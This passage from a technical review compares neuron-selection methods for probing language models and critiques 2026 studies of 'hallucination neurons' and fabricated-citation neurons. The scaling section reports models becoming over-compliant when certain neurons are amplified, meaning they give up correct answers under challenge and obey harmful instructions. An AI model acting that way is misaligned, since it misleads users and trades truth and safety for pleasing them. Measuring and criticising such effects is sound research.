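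Shifting the activations worked much better than zeroing them. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, for instance, the shift added to each selected neuron a multiple of the difference between its mean activations for the two tenses. The multiple was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the last. An intervention succeeded if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" for "makes". Shifting the top 50 class-mean neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded for 37% of words and changed 49% in total. Zeroing the same neurons changed only 1% of words and never succeeded.

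For each combination, they shifted more and more neurons until the success rate levelled off. Each row of the table covers 24 combinations and shows how often each ranking had the highest success rate at that point.

| Model | Class means | Elastic net | Gaussian | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| A separate model for each language | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

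The class-mean ranking also tended to need fewer neurons. For Spanish number in layer 12 of multilingual BERT, the ranking reached 40% with 80 neurons, while the elastic net reached 23% with 150. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the class-mean ranking is better at selecting neurons that the model uses.

However, the test favours the class-mean ranking, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and the ranking sorts neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of k neurons gives a larger total shift. The class-mean ranking may therefore change more words because it moves the activations further, which could also explain why it causes more unintended changes than the other rankings. A fairer test would use the same total shift for every ranking.

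The elastic net had the highest success rate in all nine English tense combinations, although in seven of them it shifted more neurons than the class-mean ranking did.

The Gaussian ranking gives the clearest sign that the neurons that best encode an attribute are not necessarily the ones the model uses most. It was the best ranking for predicting attributes from few neurons, but it led in only 2 of the 72 intervention tests. This evidence is imperfect, because the neurons chosen by the Gaussian ranking may have smaller differences between class means, in which case the intervention shifts them less.

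### Scoring methods by agreement

Fan and colleagues scored each method by how much it agreed with the others, hypothesizing that neurons found by several methods are more informative. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, treating each tag as a separate yes-or-no property with balanced classes. For the penalized probes, they set λ1 and λ2 to 0.01. Another method, IoU, measures how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the property.

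They used two scores. The first is the average Jaccard overlap between a method's neurons and those of each other method. The second combines the other methods' rankings, giving more points to higher-ranked neurons, and measures the method's overlap with the neurons that get the most points. The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

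| Method | Average overlap | Vote score |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Ridge had the highest accuracy in the earlier test but agrees much less with the other methods, so which penalty looks best depends on the score used.

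Methods can agree closely because they share a bias. The lasso and the elastic net minimize similar objectives and shared up to 64% of their top neurons, so each raises the other's score. Fan and colleagues warn that a group of similar methods can sway the vote. They also note that a method would score badly if it found neurons that all the others missed.

The class-mean ranking seems less open to this objection, but it may still belong with the lasso and the elastic net in a group of methods that vote similarly. It agreed most with the elastic net, with an overlap of up to 66%, and shared at most 30% of its neurons with IoU, which also works directly from activations. A penalized fit starts from the class means, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to them.

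The scores also count two methods as disagreeing when they pick different neurons that carry the same signal. This may explain the low scores of the lasso and the elastic net in the last layer. In BERT, their vote scores fell from about 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while the score for class means fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, ridge scored higher than the lasso and the elastic net. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in these layers are highly correlated. If so, the L1 penalty may have made the two methods pick arbitrarily among similar neurons, rather than pick worse ones.

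### Methods compared at the same k

Gurnee and colleagues compared selection methods on feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted more than 100 properties, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. They used each method to select the same number of neurons, k, then retrained a logistic probe on those neurons and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on new examples. The table shows the best layer's score, averaged over models and properties.

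| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

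Mean difference is the two-class version of class-mean ranking, and mutual information also scores each neuron separately. A fifth method, the F-statistic, divides the variation between classes by the variation within them. Its scores were almost identical to those for mean difference, so adjusting for the neurons' scales had little effect here.

The L1 probe beats only random selection at finding the best single neuron. It overtakes mean difference at k = 3 and leads by 1.6 points at k = 8. This fits how the methods work, since only the L1 probe accounts for what the other neurons already contribute. The gain is small for a method that takes 27 times as long, though it still takes only eight seconds.

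For k of 6 or more, the L1 probe scores slightly higher than exact search. The search is exact only for its own training objective. Gurnee and colleagues also restricted it to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger k. The L1 probe selected from 1,024 neurons, also filtered by mean difference.

This filter probably makes a joint fit perform worse than it could. A neuron that only cancels noise has the same mean in both classes, so the filter removes it before the L1 probe is fitted. Removing such neurons is an advantage for anyone who wants neurons that represent the property.

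### What Gurnee and colleagues recommend

The later paper *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* credits Gurnee and colleagues with a different recommendation from the one they make. It says they introduced and systematically evaluated an "L1-then-L2 protocol", in which an L1 probe selects neurons and an L2 probe measures their accuracy. It also says their neurons came from GPT-2 and LLaMA, but the experiments used Pythia.

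In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, L1 selection is one of the existing methods, and they attribute it to Dalvi and colleagues. They do retrain a logistic probe on the selected neurons, but they do this for every method. Their advice depends on the purpose:

- For speed, they recommend mean difference.
- For testing many values of k, they recommend adaptive thresholding. This trains an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those and repeats with a smaller k each time.
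- For a guarantee that the set is the best of its size, they recommend exact search, if the computing time is available.

Adaptive thresholding is the closest of these to the probes discussed here. Each time it discards neurons, it retrains on the rest, so their new weights no longer depend on the discarded ones. This addresses the weakness of ranking neurons by a single large fit. But the published comparison doesn't include adaptive thresholding, so the table gives no evidence that it beats a single L1 fit.

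### L1 selection against single-neuron AUC

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compares its L1 selection with a method that scores each neuron separately. The score is the neuron's AUC, the probability that its activation is higher for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human one. The study keeps neurons that have an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 and pass a strict significance test.

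For GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, the L1 probe selects 58 to 74 neurons and the AUC rule selects 238 to 784, which is 4 to 13 times as many. For GPT-2, the two sets are almost the same size, with 85 and 86 neurons. For Cohere, the AUC set is smaller, with 38 neurons against 72.

The Jaccard overlap between the two sets is only 0.05 to 0.19, and the study concludes that the methods select largely different neurons. That doesn't follow for the four generators with large AUC sets. If one set is 13 times as large as the other, their overlap can't exceed 0.08, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The conclusion is safer for GPT-2, where each set has about 85 neurons, so an overlap of 0.19 means they share about 27.

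The study also claims that L1 performs as well or better with fewer neurons for those four generators, but its appendix describes the ablation behind this claim in two ways. It first says that the test fixes all neurons outside the selected set at their mean, so a small loss of accuracy would show that the selected neurons are enough by themselves. It then reports the results as the loss from ablating the selected neurons. For L1, these losses are 0.03 to 0.11 points, the same as in the study's main test, which fixes the selected neurons and leaves the others alone.

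The second description therefore seems to be the right one, at least for L1. If it also applies to the AUC sets, the full probe relies more on the AUC neurons than on the L1 neurons, since fixing the AUC neurons lowers the score by 0.52 to 6.90 points. This is unsurprising because the AUC sets have several times as many neurons, and it doesn't show which set predicts better. For Cohere, fixing the L1 neurons lowers the score more (1.06 points against 0.28), but there the L1 set is almost twice as large. To compare the methods fairly, the study could retrain one probe on the neurons L1 selects and another on the same number of top-ranked neurons by AUC.

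The AUC rule applies the same cut-off to every generator and finds between 38 and 784 neurons, depending on the generator, while the L1 probe selects between 58 and 85. The number of neurons an L1 probe keeps is therefore weak evidence of how many carry the signal.

### When to fit neurons together

Fitting all neurons jointly should select better neurons than scoring each one separately when the neurons complement one another. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they checked. The best neuron to combine with one of these is another that responds to the phrase but has different false positives, and separate scores can't identify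 it.

Scoring neurons separately can also fill a small set of k neurons with redundant copies. In the earlier example of five identical neurons and four weaker, independent ones, this method would choose the five copies, as the elastic net did.

When the goal is to find every neuron that carries a property, redundant neurons should be included, and methods that score each neuron separately keep them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data. They suggest iterative pruning, which removes the selected neurons and repeats the search on the rest. This takes many fits, while a class-mean ranking covers all the neurons in one pass but misses neurons that are informative only in combination.

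Separate scores should also be more stable when labelled data is scarce. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.3 with the label. With 100 examples, the gap between their measured label correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so their separate scores remain close. An unpenalized joint fit multiplies this gap by 20, so the two weights typically differ by 0.6, though they add up to only about 0.3. An L1 probe will usually drop one of the two neurons.

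None of these comparisons varied the number of examples, so this advantage remains a prediction. Scoring neurons separately doesn't prevent chance correlations, so a study with so few examples needs a significance test that accounts for the number of neurons, whichever method it uses.

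## Do hallucination neurons found by an L1 probe hold up?

Hallucination neurons found by an L1 probe help predict false answers to new, similar questions. But many other neurons carry the same signal, and there is little evidence that changing the selected neurons makes a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues claimed in December 2025 that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons detects hallucinations, that these neurons control how readily a model complies with its user, and that they form during pretraining. Several groups tested parts of these claims in 2026.

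### Measuring a neuron's contribution

A large activation has little effect if the layer's second matrix multiplies it by small numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore measure each neuron's contribution to its layer's output with a ratio called CETT. The neuron's own output vector is its activation times its column of the second matrix, and at each token

CETT = (length of the neuron's output vector) / (length of the layer's whole output vector)

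Lengths are never negative, so CETT measures how much a neuron adds but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues average CETT separately over the tokens that state the answer and over the other tokens in the response.

### Pairing true and false answers

The training data comes from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model answers each question ten times with random sampling, and Gao and colleagues keep only the questions it always gets right or always gets wrong without refusing to answer. This removes lucky guesses and occasional slips. They collect 1,000 questions of each kind and use GPT-4o to find the answer tokens.

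Each response gives the probe two examples, one for the answer tokens and one for the rest. The label is 1 for the answer tokens of a false response and 0 for the other three kinds of example. This labelling is meant to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or stay active throughout a false response. (The paper's formula swaps the labels of true and false answers, but its text is clear.)

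This labelling can have the opposite effect. A neuron that is active on every answer token and inactive on all others can't distinguish true answers from false ones. With equal numbers of the four kinds of example, it still has a correlation of 0.58 with the label, because two-thirds of the negative examples come from non-answer tokens. The probe may give it a positive weight if the neurons that do respond to false answers are noisy. Comparing each selected neuron's average contribution on true answer tokens with its average on false ones would reveal such cases.

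### Fitting the probe

Gao and colleagues fit an L1 logistic probe to all the feed-forward neurons at once. They choose C to maximize the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second score penalizes sets that include neurons the model needs for answering questions. Because TriviaQA accuracy under suppression is used to choose C, it is no longer an independent test.

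They keep only neurons with positive weights, since a larger contribution from these raises the predicted chance of a hallucination. But the probe fits all the weights together, so a neuron can get a positive weight because it corrects for the effect of other neurons on the prediction, even if it isn't more active during hallucinations.

The L1 probe selects between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand. It selects about 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B.

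### Detection

Gao and colleagues test the probes on one sampled response per question, with true and false answers balanced. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Each cell gives accuracy for the selected neurons, then for the same number of random neurons.

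| Model (accuracy, %) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
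| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons do better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, although the paper claims an advantage across all models and settings. Probes trained only on TriviaQA also work on biomedical questions, so they don't just memorize the training set.

The comparison with random neurons shows that selection helps at this size, but not that the signal is confined to a few neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neurons, k. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, using activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. They ranked neurons by individual AUC, not by L1 weight. The top-ranked neurons beat random ones mainly when k was below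 about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. For every model, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUC within 0.007 of the best result and higher than that of a probe on the whole layer.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions. Selecting neurons can help when the set is extremely sparse, but random sets are competitive at larger sizes. Gao and colleagues' sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B are small enough for selection to matter.

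The evidence that these neurons form during pretraining is also about detection. Gao and colleagues applied the probes to the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the probes still separated true answers from false ones better than chance. The selected neurons' weights also changed less than average during instruction training, so the signal seems to exist before that training. But they compared the probes with guessing, not with random neurons, so the result doesn't show that the signal in the base models is concentrated in the selected neurons.

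### Scaling the neurons

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They measured how often the model accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when challenged, or obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points for each unit increase in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the tendency to give in when challenged rose and then fell.

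Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result. Their four tests measure compliance, not whether the model answers ordinary factual questions correctly. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons alone isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

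The original account of the experiment doesn't include a comparison with random neurons, but a later replication on Gemma-3-4B does. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen selected 38 neurons that detected TriviaQA hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. Amplifying them raised compliance with misleading context by 6.3 points. According to *Current results*, a page from the same project, compliance rose by 2.09 points per unit of scaling, compared with 0.02 for sets of 38 random neurons. The replication appears on a personal website, but it is the clearest support for the claim about compliance.

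Nguyen found that 86% of the benchmark's items got the same result at every scaling factor, so the effect came from the other 14%. At high factors, the model often wrote out its answer instead of giving a letter, and the scoring program wrongly counted this as resistance to the misleading context.

Random neurons are a weak control here too. Tripling a neuron's activation has little effect if its contribution is tiny, and an L1 probe on unscaled contributions favours neurons whose contributions vary a lot. A better control would use unselected neurons with equally large contributions. The labelling problem also suggests another explanation for the effect. If some selected neurons respond to answers in general, amplifying them might make the model more likely to give any answer, whether or not it is hallucinated.

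### Does the probe select from correlated clusters?

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, published in September 2026, re-examined the claims with five diagnostics (D1 to D5). It used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, with 2,000 samples each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. It set C to 1.0 instead of tuning it, and kept neurons with either positive or negative weights.

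The probes selected between two and nine neurons. On Gemma, they reached an AUC of 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open, and MedGemma's results were slightly lower. The paper treats the TriviaQA and BioASQ results as better than the original detection results, but it compares different quantities. Its gaps are the AUC minus 0.5, while the original gaps are the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random ones. The paper also counts refusals as wrong answers, so some of its "hallucinated" examples may be refusals, which could be easier to detect.

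The first three diagnostics test whether the selected neurons have substitutes. D1 counts how many have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with an unselected neuron. D2 refits the probe to five bootstrap samples, drawn from the training data with replacement, and measures the average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets. D3 fits an L2 probe and checks how many of the L1 neurons are among its top-ranked neurons. These are the results for Gemma, using a separate run for TriviaQA that selected ten neurons:

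| Dataset | Neurons selected | D1: with a correlated partner | D2: overlap between refits | D3: also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

The paper concludes from these results that the L1 probe picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, as theory predicts, rather than neurons with unique information.

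D1 alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of each neuron's variance unexplained by the other. In the earlier calculation, the lasso nearly always kept both of two equally good neurons even when their correlation was 0.8. Correlations here reach 0.973, so some partners could be close substitutes, but others probably aren't. The paper also doesn't report how often a randomly chosen neuron has a partner above 0.7, which may be common with nearly 350,000 neurons to choose from.

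D2 measures the instability directly. An overlap of 0.47 means two sets of ten neurons share about six. As in the BERT study of AI-written text, the refits share many examples, which probably inflates the overlap. Nguyen found a related instability in the replication on Gemma-3-4B. The neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the probe when Nguyen loosened the penalty, which sometimes happens with correlated neurons.

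D3 fits the same explanation, since an L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons and lowers each one's rank. But the penalty strengths can also make the two rankings differ, so a small overlap doesn't prove that the selected neurons have close substitutes.

### Does suppressing the neurons change factual answers?

For D4, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and measured the model's accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. For comparison, it tested random neurons from the same layers.

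| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma on BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

The difference between the first two columns is statistically significant for both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), and the paper cites this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it if they promoted hallucination. One possible reason is that the selected sets include neurons with negative weights, which are more active during true answers.

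The comparison with random neurons is also weak. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and suppressing the selected ones lowered it by 2.4, a difference of five answers in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction. The significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with suppression of random neurons.

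The p-values may also be too small. Gemma's accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points between seeds. Independent samples of 500 questions would vary by about 2 points, so the seeds probably used the same questions. If the test pooled the seeds, it counted each question several times.

Two other studies found no reliable effect on factual errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) scaled the selected neurons of three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 held-out questions in each of six subject areas. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and tripling them changed it even less. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer four models on four medical datasets by changing the neurons with the highest CETT or by shifting activations along directions associated with hallucination. Neither gave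 reliable control, and changing the chosen neurons was not meaningfully better than changing random ones.

These null results don't contradict the finding about compliance, because a model might give in more readily to a misleading prompt without making more mistakes on plain questions.

### Do different datasets give the same neurons?

D5 compares the neurons selected on different datasets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets share one. The BioASQ and NQ-Open sets share none, so no neuron is in all three. Gemma's TriviaQA set also shares three neurons with MedGemma's BioASQ set.

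Random sets this small would almost never share a neuron, so even one shared neuron is statistically significant. This is a weak test, though, because neurons that are simply more active when the model answers a question could also recur. The neuron that recurs most, number 4146 in layer 16, appears in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. The paper proposes it for further causal tests but doesn't ablate it alone.

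Probes can transfer between datasets even when they use different neurons. The table shows the AUC of each Gemma probe on each dataset. These runs are separate from those that produced the main detection results for BioASQ and NQ-Open.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
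| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe reaches 0.809 on BioASQ, although the probes for the two datasets selected no neurons in common. This is the best evidence against a unique set of hallucination neurons, because it shows that different neurons can detect some of the same errors. The transfer is incomplete, since the BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy on the other two datasets is about 50%, the same as guessing. Its cut-off between true and false would need recalibrating.

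*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* finds that the selected neurons can be used to detect hallucinations and have a causal effect as a group. It also finds that the evidence doesn't support localization, the claim that these particular neurons uniquely encode hallucination. Its findings on detection and localization are well supported, but the suppression results are too small and inconsistent to establish control. The paper suggests intervening on unselected neurons that correlate with the selected ones as a stronger test. As of early October 2026, Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

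### Transfer across subject areas

Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer across more varied tasks, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an L1 probe on each of six domains, choosing C by cross-validation, and tested each probe on all six. The mean AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the averages over the five models.

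| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

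Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. Their results clearly show that a probe trained on one of these tasks is unreliable on the others, but that unreliability could have other causes.

One is that the tasks have different formats. The general questions come from TriviaQA and need a written answer. The legal and science questions are multiple choice, the financial task is to classify a sentence's sentiment, and the moral and code tasks each have two possible answers. A wrong moral judgement or a misclassified sentence counts as a hallucination here, although neither is a fabricated fact.

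In tasks with a fixed set of answers, a probe may predict errors just by detecting which answer the model gave. Suppose a model labels too many actions "wrong". Its "wrong" verdicts will contain more errors than its "acceptable" ones, so neurons that track the verdict will predict errors. On another task, the same neurons might be active for the more reliable answer, and the probe's AUC would fall below 0.5.

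Some transfers did fall well below 0.5. The code probe for Nemotron-4B scored 0.210 on moral questions. That test used only 66 examples, but chance alone would rarely produce a score that low. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such results as active interference between domains, but a difference in answer habits would produce them too.

The format could also explain why probes transferred best between legal and science questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured reasoning, but they are also the only two multiple-choice tasks. In the original study and the re-examination, probes transferred better between general and biomedical questions, and all of those tasks used written answers. A fair test of how subject area affects transfer would use the same question format in every domain.

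Arbitrary selection among correlated neurons is less likely to be the main cause, because swapping one neuron for a near-duplicate shouldn't affect detection as long as the two remain correlated. Arbitrary selection does make the selected sets hard to compare, though. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a probe on the same domain with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.467, so finding different neurons in two domains would be weak evidence of different mechanisms.

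The probe transfers less well if that correlation doesn't hold in the new domain. Two neurons might be nearly interchangeable on trivia questions, while only one still tracks errors on legal questions. An L1 probe trained on trivia could keep only the wrong one, whereas an L2 probe would give weight to both. Vaddi and Vaddi didn't test an L2 probe, so their results can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the L1 penalty.

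They also transferred each probe with its original weights, so a failure doesn't show whether the neurons or the weights were wrong for the new domain. *NeuroActiSep* tests the neurons separately by selecting them on CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and then training new probes on them for other factual question sets. These probes performed about as well as probes on the model's internal representations. But all the tasks are factual, so the results don't show whether the neurons would also work for legal or moral questions.

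### Fabricated citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found a similar failure to transfer within a single task. They asked language models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a bibliographic database and web searches. Errors were most common in author names. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B gave the correct authors for 13.1% of them.

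They first trained L2 probes on this model's full hidden state, one for each field. The probes had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. L2 probes don't select neurons, so the poor transfer can't be explained by an L1 penalty choosing neurons arbitrarily. But the fields contain very different text, and that alone could be enough to make a probe trained on names fail on years. Transfer between fields was noticeably better in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

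To find neurons for each field, Chen and colleagues computed CETT for all 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and trained elastic-net probes with an L1 share of 0.8, so λ1 = 0.8α and λ2 = 0.1α, where α is the overall penalty strength. They refitted each probe on 20 random half-samples of the training data and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

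When the procedure was repeated with randomly shuffled labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold. This is good evidence that the original neurons weren't selected because of chance correlations, but it doesn't show that only they carry the signal.

The threshold can remove redundant neurons. If an L1 probe picks one of two near-duplicate neurons at random in each fit, each appears in about half of the fits and neither passes the threshold. An L2 term can prevent this by keeping both, and Chen and colleagues say they included one to make selection more stable among correlated neurons. But they report no run with an L1 penalty alone, so the study doesn't isolate the L2 term's effect.

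The L1 share also isn't enough to tell how much the L2 term matters, because that depends on the scale of the inputs. On standardized inputs, with a penalty weak enough to keep many neurons, the L2 term would mostly affect near-duplicate neurons. If the raw CETT values vary by only about 0.001, the L2 term could dominate the fit at the same L1 share, and the probe would then come close to scoring each neuron separately.

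Chen and colleagues then changed the selected neurons while the model wrote roughly 100 references under each condition. The table shows the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field (accuracy, %) | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
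| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Suppressing the selected neurons improved titles and authors by about six points each, hardly changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. With about 100 references, six points is about six references, so even the two gains could be due to chance.

The selected neurons look better than random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). But the random control lowered title accuracy by 16.4 points, which is puzzling because it changed at most a few hundred of nearly 1.8 million neurons. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, changing random neurons had almost no effect. If something other than changing the neurons lowered the control's scores, the comparison makes the selected neurons look better than they should.

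Amplification had larger effects, but most weren't specific to the targeted field. Multiplying the title neurons by four lowered title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also lowered author accuracy to 0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage to the model's output. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison. The DOI neurons are the most convincing case, since amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points while accuracy on the other four fields rose.
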